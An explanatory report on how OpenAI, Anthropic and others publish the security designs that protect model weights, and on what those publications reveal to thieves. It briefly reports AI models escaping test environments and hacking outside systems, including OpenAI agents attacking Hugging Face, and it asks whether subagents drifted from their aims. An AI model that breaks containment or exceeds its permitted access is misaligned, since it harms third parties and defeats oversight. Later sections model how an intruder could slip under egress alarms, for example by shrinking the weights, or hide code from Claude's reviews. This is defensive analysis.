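# How frontier AI developers publish the designs that secure their own infrastructure

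## What AI developers have published about their own security

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, protect those models with access rules, locked buildings and staff who monitor logs. Since 2023, some of them have published accounts of how they do it. These range from an outline of OpenAI's training clusters to a list of Anthropic's security goals with dates. In the summer of 2026, both companies also published reports on security tests that had gone wrong. Governments, customers and other security teams can use these documents to judge how well a developer protects its models, and presumably so can people who want to steal the models.

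### What there is to steal

Most of this writing concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in one or more files, and anyone with a copy can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the nonprofit research organization RAND that gave the field much of its vocabulary, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs very little by comparison. RAND's estimate at the time was under half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write).

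A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and nobody can take that copy back. A thief who runs the weights on other machines also escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards, which is why Anthropic put weights at the center of *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its report on the defenses around Claude Opus 4. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had permanently leaked by 2024.

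Model weights have to be on machines that are reachable over a network, because they are used to answer requests that arrive over the internet and researchers need them on the training clusters. Those machines also have to decrypt the weights before using them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) gives two examples of valuable secrets that can instead be kept offline, cryptocurrency "cold wallets" and the root keys used to verify the identity of websites.

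The size of frontier model weights helps defenders. The weights run to terabytes, so they are hard to move unnoticed, and the think tank IAPS points out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that no one can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. Copying two terabytes out over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the network limits outbound traffic to ten megabits per second, the same copy takes more than eighteen days, and someone may well notice in that time.

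Training methods have no such protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats them as a separate problem, because know-how is scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it. Developers also hold their users' data. Anthropic's 2025 report covers only the weights and leaves training methods and user data to the company's wider security program.

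### From whom

The obvious thieves are criminals and spies. IAPS names China and Russia as likely attackers of AI data centers. It also describes a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023, which the company did not report to the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) mentions a phishing campaign against the company's employees. Employees may also steal, either on their own initiative or because someone bribes or threatens them. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that such insiders were a significant risk.

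The newest addition to the list of potential attackers is the AI model itself. Anthropic's 2025 list, which ranges from hacktivists to state hacking groups, includes only people. By October 2026, Anthropic was writing in its Frontier Safety Roadmap about watching for concerning behavior by insiders "both human and AI". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI models had already broken out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

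### The basic controls

The same few terms appear in nearly every document, and they are easiest to explain with an example of a break-in. Suppose an attacker has got hold of an engineer's login.

Under *least privilege*, each account can access only what its owner needs for the job, so most accounts can't reach the model weights. For those that can, *multi-party authorization* requires a second person to approve the request, so an attacker with a stolen login can't get access alone. Anthropic describes such a rule for its weights, as does OpenAI in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). At both companies, the permission expires after a set period.

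Next the attacker has to get the files out. *Egress control* limits where data may go from a protected network, or how much may leave. OpenAI's research environment allows traffic only to destinations on an approved list, called an *allowlist*. Anthropic has begun to limit the volume of outgoing data, which helps protect the weights because they are so large. Anthropic also keeps an allowlist of programs for its employees' computers, so that unapproved software will not start.

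A *sandbox* is an isolated environment for running untrusted code, including code that a model has just written. Most of the other controls keep intruders away from something valuable, whereas a sandbox has to contain what runs inside it. This containment failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

All of this relies on *defense in depth*, the practice of layering several controls on the assumption that some will fail. The controls have to be independent for this to work. For example, requiring a second approver adds little protection if the attacker can also log in as that approver.

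### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system secure is meaningful only if the attacker is specified. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of operation that a system at each level should withstand.

| Level | Attack the system should withstand | Who might mount it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; people who fire known attacks at everyone |
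| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorist organizations, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can repeat over a hundred times a year |
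| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the few operations they care about most |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has all the controls of SL1 to SL3. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

RAND built the scale largely from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL2 is therefore fairly well defined, but one about SL4 depends on measures that the experts disputed.

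Anthropic's "ASL-3" comes from the company's own scale, not RAND's, and that scale covers misuse of models as well as theft. RAND's SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers only "basic" insiders, those without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes employees who have that access or can request it, and states that target the company specifically.

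### The main publications

- **July 2023.** Anthropic posted "Frontier Model Security", to which its 2025 report refers readers for more on two-party control of access to weights.
- **May 3, 2024.** OpenAI proposed six security measures for AI infrastructure in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*.
- **June 5, 2024.** OpenAI outlined the architecture of its research supercomputers in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*.
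- **May 2025.** Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections, including some of the more than 100 security controls it had added.
- **June 2025.** Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) set out design principles for running a model while shielding both its weights and its users' data.
- **February 2026.** Anthropic set the first goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive page, dates to February 19.
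- **July 30, 2026.** Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which, as Reuters reported, Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security evaluations.
- **August 18, 2026.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation and monitoring for its research workloads after the Hugging Face incident.
- **August 31, 2026.** Anthropic published new rules for cybersecurity evaluations in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, along with company-wide changes that, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, include blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default.

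### Five kinds of document

Only some of these documents describe how the companies protect themselves. Checking whether a document is true means asking a different question for each kind.

**A description of a system in use** is a claim about how a company runs its systems at the time of publication, and it is wrong if the company doesn't run them that way. OpenAI's June 2024 article and Anthropic's ASL-3 report are both descriptions of this kind, but some of their wording is tentative. OpenAI introduces its list of protections for weights with the phrase "These measures may include", which commits it to less than the rest of the article does, and Anthropic calls its limits on outbound bandwidth "preliminary". OpenAI also presented its article as a snapshot, and one from June 2024 is weak evidence about the company's clusters at the end of 2026.

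**A reference design**, such as the confidential inference paper, describes how someone could build a system. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents the paper as an approach to using existing hardware protections for weights and user data. A reference design can be sound even if nobody runs it, and challenging it means finding a flaw in its reasoning.

**A proposal to the industry** describes what should exist. In a May 2024 article, OpenAI called for AI chips that could prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until they were loaded, and it wrote that the success of this technology was "far from given". The article is not evidence of how OpenAI protected its weights in 2024, although a few sentences, such as one on using its own models to analyze security data, describe what OpenAI was already doing.

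Anthropic's roadmap includes a public goal that commits the company to completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. No one can say the company has missed the goal before that date. Afterwards, it will be easy to check that Anthropic reported on the goal but harder to check that it did the work. Anthropic also reserves the right to change its goals, and logs the changes on the roadmap's page.

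**An account of a failure** is a claim about the past that the company would generally have preferred not to make. It has some credibility because firms have little reason to invent embarrassing incidents. They do have reason to describe them selectively, so the main doubt is whether the account is complete.

Published documents mix different kinds of statements, so a reader has to classify them sentence by sentence. In its post of August 18, 2026, OpenAI acknowledges an incident, lists network controls it has already put in place, describes other requirements it has only "started implementing", and promises a technical report.

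### Who publishes

Every document in the list comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Pattern Labs co-authored one of them. Other large developers, particularly Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers, may have published documents that the list doesn't include.

There is some related material on Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) presents hardware protections that Google Cloud offers its customers, but does not describe how Google guards the weights of its own Gemini models. Microsoft appears indirectly, because OpenAI built the research environment it described in 2024 on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model under development had hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*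 (2026), an article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu.

Part of the difference may come from business models. Several Chinese developers release their weights for anyone to download, as Meta has often done, and RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it has no value. These developers still have unreleased models and training methods to protect, but they have less to explain about how they protect the models they release.

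Few people write about this subject, and their work also overlaps. A co-author of RAND's 2024 report worked at Pattern Labs, the firm that wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular, and ITPro identifies it as the outside tester involved in the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

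## Three views on how much a developer should publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about their security and deliberately left parts of it out. People who work on security and AI policy disagree about how much developers should publish. Some want them to publish as much as possible, so that others can copy good designs and point out bad ones. Others would publish an outline and withhold details that would help a thief. A third group cares less about how much a company publishes than about whether anyone independent has checked its security. Many people hold more than one of these views. In its June 2024 article on its research clusters, OpenAI first offers help to other labs and later declines to describe how it detects intruders.

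### Publish designs so that others can use and correct them

OpenAI hoped that its article would "assist other AI research labs and security professionals" in securing their own systems. It also mentioned in parentheses that it was hiring. Recruitment is another motive for publishing, since security engineers like to know what they would be working on.

Anthropic publishes its goals partly to manage its own staff. Many of the goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* need different departments to work together, and the company hopes that stating them in public will be a "forcing function" that pushes them to do so. Anthropic believes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need, had this effect on the ASL-3 work, though nobody can say how long that work would have taken without a public promise. In May 2026, the company decided against a new public goal on data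 retention because it thought other internal processes would create enough pressure.

This benefit requires only an outsider who would notice a missed deadline, so it doesn't depend on other labs copying anything. Anthropic also hopes other developers will take inspiration from its goals and publish their own, "that we can learn from in turn", and it wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practices are heading.

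The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 added urgency to the case for sharing. A few weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in *The Defender's Window* that AI models are making old security flaws easier to find, so defenders everywhere have to find them first. He asked AI labs, security vendors and other companies to share "validated findings, fixes, and practical playbooks", because "No company can do this alone."

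In a small demonstration, Brockman had ChatGPT inspect his personal website, and in about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including settings that let strangers forge email from him. He described several of the issues publicly, but only after ChatGPT had spent an hour fixing them. His request is also narrower than a call to publish whole designs. Thousands of sites may share a flaw like the one in his email settings, so a fix is useful to all of them, whereas a security architecture belongs to one company. He describes OpenAI's own defenses in four general paragraphs.

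Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wanted much more disclosure. "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," he said in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Days later he called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that he asked for every execution trace (the step-by-step record of what an agent did) from OpenAI's agents and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July.

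Delangue has a commercial interest in openness because his company hosts open models, and the company had just been hacked. But people without his stake made similar requests. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security think tank at Georgetown University. She wanted far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at the startup Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its aims, which even a complete description of OpenAI's network couldn't have shown.

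The legal scholar Peter Swire, a former White House privacy adviser, set out the conditions under which openness improves security in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004). He wrote that advocates of openness assume disclosure gives attackers little or no help, leads to better-designed defenses, and spreads good defenses to other people. He thought at least one of these assumptions often fails in practice.

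### Kerckhoffs's principle and where it stops working

Much of the enthusiasm for openness in computer security comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key can be short and easy to replace, so it should be the only secret.

An AI developer that suspects a leak can change its passwords, login tokens and encryption keys in minutes. But it can't move a building that quickly, and teaching hundreds of people a new approval process may take months. If the safety of the weights depends on attackers not knowing where a building is or how approvals work, one disclosure does lasting damage.

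Publishing a cipher also lets outsiders test it in a way that publishing a security architecture does not. Swire (2001) pointed out in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that the RSA encryption system has been public since its invention, and that cryptographers trust it because it has survived vigorous attack. Anyone with a laptop can try to break RSA, whereas nobody can download OpenAI's research cluster and do the same. Readers of OpenAI's article can spot a mistake in the reasoning, but they can't find out whether an engineer left part of the system unprotected.

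Kerckhoffs's principle is also advice about design, and it doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A company can assume that attackers know everything about its systems, build accordingly, and still publish nothing.

Swire explained the difference between ciphers and fortresses with the example of a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next one walks around it, and so does everyone he tells. Hidden defenses therefore lose their value when attackers can easily try again and again, learn from each attempt and pass on what they learn. These conditions apply to a firewall program that many companies use. Hiding works better when the target is unusual and attackers can't practice on it.

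A frontier developer's infrastructure combines widely used products with parts specific to the company. OpenAI's research environment runs on Azure and on Kubernetes, a program for managing computing workloads. Hackers already practice on both, so keeping quiet about them gains little. The access-management service and the allowlist are particular to OpenAI, so secrecy about their details should last longer.

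Aitel (2004), a security practitioner, disputed the comparison with physical security in a mailing list reply to Swire. Aitel asked whether Swire would know if someone had hacked him that day, and whether he would know if someone had stolen his chair. People notice when a chair is gone, but copying data leaves the original in place. The objection also applies to model weights. A developer may never learn that a thief has copied them, let alone whether the thief had read what it published about its security.

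### Publish the outline and withhold what helps an attacker

In its article, OpenAI names several of its protections. For detection, it mentions a "mosaic of detective controls" whose details are "intentionally withheld". It also reports that an outside consultancy carried out a penetration test, a simulated attack to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't name the firm or give the results.

Anthropic redacted its roadmap for reasons that include protecting intellectual property and "not giving too much information about our current protections to threat actors". The first reason mainly concerns competitors and the second concerns thieves, but readers can't tell which one explains a given redaction. All full-time employees can read the full version, along with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. The redactions therefore don't prevent a bribed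 employee from passing the contents on.

The argument for withholding details is that a published design lets an attacker skip some of the risky steps in reconnaissance, the work of finding out how a target operates before attacking it. A thief who wants model weights has to learn where the company stores them, who can approve access, how staff log in and where the network lets data go. Reading what the company has published is easy, and the company is unlikely to notice. To learn the rest, the thief may have to approach employees or get in with a stolen login and look around, and any of those steps could raise an alarm.

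Suppose, as an invented example, that each exploratory step inside the network has an independent 5% chance of alerting the defenders. A thief who needs twenty steps has about a 64% chance of triggering at least one alert. If the company's publications save the thief ten steps, the chance falls to 40%. If they save only one, it falls to 62%, which hardly matters. So the argument depends on how much of the necessary information a publication contains.

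State hackers do this kind of research. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, studied its targets' network layouts, security measures, key technical staff and normal user behavior before breaking in, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies. Some of the information came from the victims' own websites. In some cases the group may have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts, which illustrates why a defender would keep its alert rules private.

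Reading a victim's website is common enough to have its own entry in ATT&CK, a catalog of hacking techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. *Search Victim-Owned Websites* (2020) lists Volt Typhoon, Sandworm and Kimsuky among the groups that have done it. Because preventive controls can't easily stop the technique, the entry recommends minimizing "the amount and sensitivity of data available to external parties". By that standard, even the credits at the end of OpenAI's article, which name nine contributors, give attackers some information.

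The most capable attackers may not need published designs. Rob Joyce, who then led the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference in 2016 that his team often knew networks "better than the people who designed and run them" (The Register, 2016). Volt Typhoon stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years, long enough to learn anything it could have learned from an architecture article. But some of its victims were small organizations with limited security, and a frontier developer might have detected the group sooner.

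Swire accepted that obscurity offers no security against a determined and resourceful enemy. But his interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge of new attacks often spreads slowly, and that many would-be intruders follow a script and get stuck when one step fails. If he was right, publication would mainly help criminal groups and industrial spies of middling skill, roughly the attackers that RAND puts at SL3. The strongest states don't need the help because they can do their own research, and script-followers couldn't use an architecture description anyway.

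AI may be shrinking that benefit as well. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020), last updated in May 2026, records that Kimsuky has used language models to gather information about potential targets. Brockman wrote that OpenAI uses its own models to look for attack paths through its systems, and an attacker's models could do the same once inside. As reconnaissance takes less effort, a blog post saves an attacker less work, although automated exploration can still set off alarms.

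The argument for secrecy is stronger for detection, the part that OpenAI chose to withhold. An attacker whose connection fails learns that something blocked it, but people can walk past a hidden camera again and again, Swire observed, without learning that it exists. He concluded that surveillance and intrusion detection can reasonably stay secret even where other defenses are open. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), the security engineer Adam Shostack praised Swire's later paper on the subject and highlighted the same point about surveillance.

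Swire added that a defender who publishes a photograph of the intruder also reveals that there is a camera, and perhaps where it is. A full account of how OpenAI traced its agents' movements could expose its monitoring in the same way. The transcript Schulman requested would probably expose less, because it would mainly record what the agents did.

Swire put the gains to attackers and the gains to defenders together in a two-by-two table:

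| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers gain little | Public domain | Open source |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

A developer's alert rules are like military secrets, because they are tailored to one network and would be valuable to a thief. A general design for confidential inference is closer to open source, because anyone can examine and reuse it. The hard cases fall under information sharing. For example, details of a security failure help other labs fix the same weakness, but they also show attackers where to look.

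For those cases, it matters whether defenders can share information without attackers seeing it. Swire thought public disclosure did the most good when there were many users and no way to reach only the friendly ones. There are only a few frontier developers, so they could exchange notes in private. That would not satisfy Delangue, who wants AI safety solved in the open, with access to AI for "every defender, everywhere".

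Secrecy can also make the people who rely on it complacent. In June 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret because they could give terrorists a "virtual road map". Schneier (2004) objected in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that secrecy usually contributes only to "a false sense of security". People outside a company cannot tell whether a detail it withholds is a good defense or a weakness.

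### A published design proves little until an outsider has checked it

People who want independent checks, many of whom work in AI auditing and evaluation, start from the premise that an inaccurate description misleads the lab that copies it as well as the thief who studies it.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) state this view most fully in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lead author works at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and the co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models, though not every author endorses every claim. The paper argues that transparency alone can't give people well-founded trust in a frontier developer, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. It adds that outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework".

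Supporters of auditing accept much of the case for secrecy, and expect developers to publish less about some risks as criminals and states misuse AI more. They propose that auditors examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, much as financial auditors do. The public would get a summary or redacted report, and the board would get the full version. They also think developers could and should publish more than they do now.

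A company chooses which parts of its security to describe, and it has reasons to choose the parts that make it look good. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separated two considerations that shape such choices, the effect of disclosure on security and its effect on the company's competitive position. Both considerations favor publishing a sound control that attackers can't exploit and withholding a gap in the monitoring, at least until the company has fixed it. The resulting document could give readers too favorable an impression even if every sentence in it were true.

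False claims are also easy to make, since a developer can write the same paragraph about multi-party authorization even if its system works badly. Brundage and colleagues worry that careful developers will pay for real protections while less careful ones make similar claims for less money. They also note that public information seldom reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. For example, readers learn from OpenAI's sentence about its penetration test that a reputable firm attacked the research environment, but not whether the firm got in.

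Even an honest company can be wrong about its own network. In the same talk, Joyce told defenders that they knew which technologies they had intended to use, while his team knew which were "actually in use", according to LIFARS's *NSA chief hacker reveals how he can be kept away* (2016). He was discussing network defense, not publishing designs. But a published architecture usually comes from the people who planned the system, so it may well repeat their mistakes about what is in use.

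OpenAI's experience in July 2026 gives this worry some support. In 2024 the company wrote that its detective controls were meant to "backstop" the rest of the architecture. According to ITPro, which cited a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, OpenAI did not realize that its agents had escaped from a test environment until Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, at least three days after the escape. The 2024 article could still have been accurate, since the systems may have changed and the article doesn't say whether the same monitoring covered that kind of test. But its readers had no way to judge how good the detection was.

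Checks can be more or less thorough. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but they say the top two levels aren't feasible yet. Some of the co-authors work for organizations that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest too. To address this problem, the paper calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and for payment arrangements that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

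### What evidence would change people's minds

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and a company could test some of them, such as how much a publication helps attackers. OpenAI already has internal and external red teams, which simulate attackers. It could give one team everything it has published and another team nothing, then compare how far they get and how often they set off alarms. If the first team did no better, people who favor withholding details would have less reason to object to similar articles. Supporters of openness would have more reason to favor withholding details if investigators of a real theft found that the intruder had relied on a company's own description.

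Outsiders have a harder time learning whether the documents match practice. If an auditor with proper access found the published controls running as described, and found the same a year later, skeptics would have to give the company's next publication more credit. If the auditor found that important controls weren't in use, the case for publishing more would be weaker, because other labs might have been copying a system that its own designers weren't running.

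Some advocates of secrecy might welcome auditors, while others will see them as more people who could leak secrets. A series of audits that caught real weaknesses without exposing any secrets should reassure those worried about leaks. Advocates of audits would have to reconsider if auditors approved a company's defenses shortly before an ordinary criminal group breached them, or if companies redacted so much that nobody could tell what the auditors had found.

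It also matters whether other people build on what the companies publish. OpenAI said it hoped to help other labs. The best evidence of that would be a developer that adopted a control because it had read about it, or a company that fixed a flaw because an outside reader had spotted it. Several clear cases would make it hard to argue for publishing only a bare outline. If there are none after several years, the case for publishing detailed designs becomes much weaker, though Anthropic could still say that its public deadlines get its own departments to cooperate.

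## What a description of a research environment tells an attacker

OpenAI's June 2024 article on its research clusters is more useful to an attacker where it is more specific. Some sentences name a product, so an attacker can look up its known flaws and practice on a copy. Others state a principle found in any security textbook, such as least privilege. The most valuable sentences would reveal settings, such as how many people have to approve a request or which outside addresses a cluster can contact, because an attacker normally has to break in to learn them.

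### OpenAI's controls, one by one

Jobs in the research environment run in *containers*, packages that hold a program and everything it needs. A *build pipeline* is an automated system that tests changes to the infrastructure's own code and puts them into effect. OpenAI described these controls:

| Control | What it does | What OpenAI disclosed | What an attacker could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
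| Azure Entra ID | Checks who is logging in, and looks harder at risky logins | Product and principle | Imitate a Microsoft login page; try to steal login tokens |
| Kubernetes role-based access | Limits what each user or program may do on the cluster | Product and principle, but no roles | Study Kubernetes flaws in advance; still has to find an account with a useful role |
| Admission policies | Restrict containers' privileges and network access | Principle, but no rules | Expect a crude request for full privileges to fail |
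| Egress denied by default | Blocks outbound traffic except to allowlisted destinations | The default setting, but not the list | Look for an approved destination to misuse |
| gVisor | Adds a layer between risky code and the machine's operating system | Product, but not which tasks use it | Practice breaking out of a private copy |
| Key management | Stores passwords and keys, and limits who can retrieve them | Principle only | Very little |
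| AccessManager | Sends access requests to approvers; sensitive grants expire | The tool's name and its rules in outline, but not the number of approvers or the time limits | Write a more convincing fake request; plan to deceive or recruit a second person |
| Build pipeline controls | Require several people to approve changes, and enforce the expected configuration | Principle, and roughly how often enforcement happens | Expect the pipeline to undo tampering, perhaps within hours |
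| Private links to weight storage | Reduce the storage's exposure to the internet | Principle, but no locations | Plan to get inside the network before trying the storage |

The product names are of limited value to an attacker because outsiders can often find them in other ways. Job advertisements often mention such software, and typing a staff email address into a login page sometimes reveals the company's login provider. OpenAI also left some names out, such as the vendor of the VPN that connects to its research environments, which it described only as "modern VPN technology". VPN equipment faces the internet and attackers often go after it, so that name would have been more useful to them than "Kubernetes".

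gVisor handles many of a container's requests to the operating system itself, which leaves hostile code less of the real system to attack. Anyone can download it and spend months looking for a way out without alerting OpenAI. But other companies use gVisor too, so attackers already had reason to study it, as they did with Kubernetes. The article says that it protects "some higher-risk tasks", from which a thief can infer that other tasks run without it. The thief still can't tell which ones.

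AccessManager is different because OpenAI built it, so an outsider had no obvious way to know its name. An email asking an engineer to approve an AccessManager request sounds more like it came from a colleague than one that mentions "the access system". The article also reveals that staff can search for resources in the tool, and that GPT-4 then suggests a role that would grant access. An intruder with an ordinary employee's login would therefore know where to start looking. They would still need approval for anything sensitive, and a strange request might make an approver suspicious.

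Knowing about the egress rule probably saves an intruder one mistake. Someone who didn't know about it might try to send files straight to their own server, and the blocked connection could set off an alarm. A reader of the article would look for an approved destination first, but they would have to find one themselves. OpenAI wrote that it routes traffic over private links partly to keep the list of approved destinations short.

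The article contains hardly any numbers. The closest it has to a numerical setting is how often the pipeline enforces the expected configuration, which is on every change, "usually multiple times per day". It also mentions that research sometimes needs exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate. An attacker would naturally look for these exceptions, but the article doesn't identify them, and any experienced attacker would expect a large research organization to have some.

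OpenAI introduces its list of protections for weights with "may include", but earlier in the same article it says without qualification that access to weight storage requires multi-party approval and that it denies egress by default. An attacker therefore has good reason to expect both protections.

OpenAI withheld the details of its own detection tools, but it wrote that Entra ID detects anomalous logins. An attacker with a stolen password therefore has a reason to imitate the owner's usual hours and location. Many companies have this feature, so the disclosure gives attackers little warning.

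A thief who had read the article might avoid a blocked connection and a few failed requests. They would still have to find a way in, locate the weights, get past the approvers and discover where data could leave. Some of the article's details may also be out of date, because OpenAI has since raised the security standards for its research environments, after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

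### What Anthropic's report gives away

Anthropic's ASL-3 report names almost none of the products behind its controls. It says more than OpenAI's article does about procedures and what still needed work, and a thief might find the unfinished work more interesting than the procedures.

Anthropic described its limits on outbound bandwidth as experimental and gave no figure for them. But it wrote that it expected "over time" to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed, so they weren't that low in May 2025. The company also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that. To set the limits, it had to work out how data was leaving its systems, which helped its detection.

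The two-party rule is more specific. An employee who wants access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. A thief learns from this that a stolen password won't be enough and that any access will expire quickly, though the report doesn't give the time limit. A thief could try to take over the computer of someone who already has permission, but that access would expire too.

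Anthropic also controls which programs may run on its staff's devices. According to the report, this control and the company's monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware", which implies that more sophisticated malware might get through. Skilled intruders would learn little from this description, because they often avoid such controls by misusing administration tools that the victim has already approved. A less skilled criminal who read it might try another company.

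Perhaps the most useful detail for an attacker is that Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, including minor updates to changes that people have already approved. An insider, or someone who had taken over an insider's account, could get a harmless change approved and then hide malicious code in a small update, hoping that Claude would miss it. Anthropic says it uses Claude this way especially for less sensitive files, which reduces the opportunity. For code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure, it also requires extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and a designated team for the critical parts.

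Like OpenAI, Anthropic acknowledges exceptions. Its plans for further work include "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Neither company says how many exceptions it has.

The report also states which attackers the ASL-3 standard doesn't cover: states that target Anthropic specifically, insiders who can reach the weights, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic excludes these groups because it expects testing to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That reasoning concerns misuse, but a foreign intelligence service might want the weights for unrelated commercial or military reasons.

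For such a service, the exclusion is close to an admission that Anthropic wasn't promising to keep it out. This was probably not news, since RAND had written in 2024 that nobody could reliably stop the strongest states. An employee with access to weights learns that the standard doesn't cover theft by someone like them either, though the two-party rule still applies to them. Customers and governments learn more from the exclusions than either kind of thief does, because they might otherwise assume that "highly protected" meant protected against everyone.

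### Why a developer can publish a limit and hide the number

Anthropic's bandwidth control shows how a company can describe a defense without revealing its most important detail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's weights total 2 terabytes and a thief has already got into the cluster and found a way to send data out. Copying the weights would take 200 days at 10 gigabytes a day, or 20 days at 100 gigabytes a day. The developer has set an alarm to go off when more than 50 gigabytes leave in a day.

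A thief who takes 100 gigabytes a day sets off the alarm halfway through the first day, with only a fortieth of the weights, which is of little use. At 10 gigabytes a day the alarm does not go off, but the thief must go unnoticed for more than six months while permissions expire, engineers replace machines and other monitoring continues. If those other controls have a 1% chance of catching the thief on any given day, the thief has about a 13% chance of finishing.

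Now suppose the developer has published the threshold. The thief sends 49 gigabytes a day, never triggers the alarm and needs 41 days to finish. With the same 1% daily risk from everything else, the chance of finishing rises to about 66%. Knowing that the limit is 50 gigabytes therefore helps the thief much more than knowing only that a limit exists, since they would then have to guess its value.

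Publishing that a limit exists can also deter thieves. One who expects to need half a year inside the network, or to be caught on the first day, may decide not to try. But publishing the limit also warns a careless thief who would otherwise have copied at full speed and set off the alarm. In the example, slowing down raises that thief's chance of success from almost zero to 13%. Publication benefits the developer only if it deters enough would-be thieves, and nobody outside the companies has data on that.

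An alarm's threshold is easier to keep secret than a hard cap. If the network is capped at 50 gigabytes a day, an intruder can find the cap by sending data faster until the connection slows down. An alarm gives the intruder no such sign, like the hidden camera in Swire's comparison. Anthropic's report describes both mechanisms. The controls restrict how fast data can leave, and security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use.

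A thief may also be able to shrink the files. If the weights use 16 bits per number, storing them at 4 bits would cut 2 terabytes to half a terabyte, though the model would lose some quality. Copying them would then take 50 days even at 10 gigabytes a day, and the thief in the example would have about a 60% chance of finishing. So a developer that sets its threshold by the size of the original files will set it too high. This is another reason to keep the threshold private, since an attacker who knew it could work out whether the developer had made this mistake.

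### Have intruders used published designs?

If articles like OpenAI's give thieves real help, some trace of it might appear in the intrusions and leaks that have become public.

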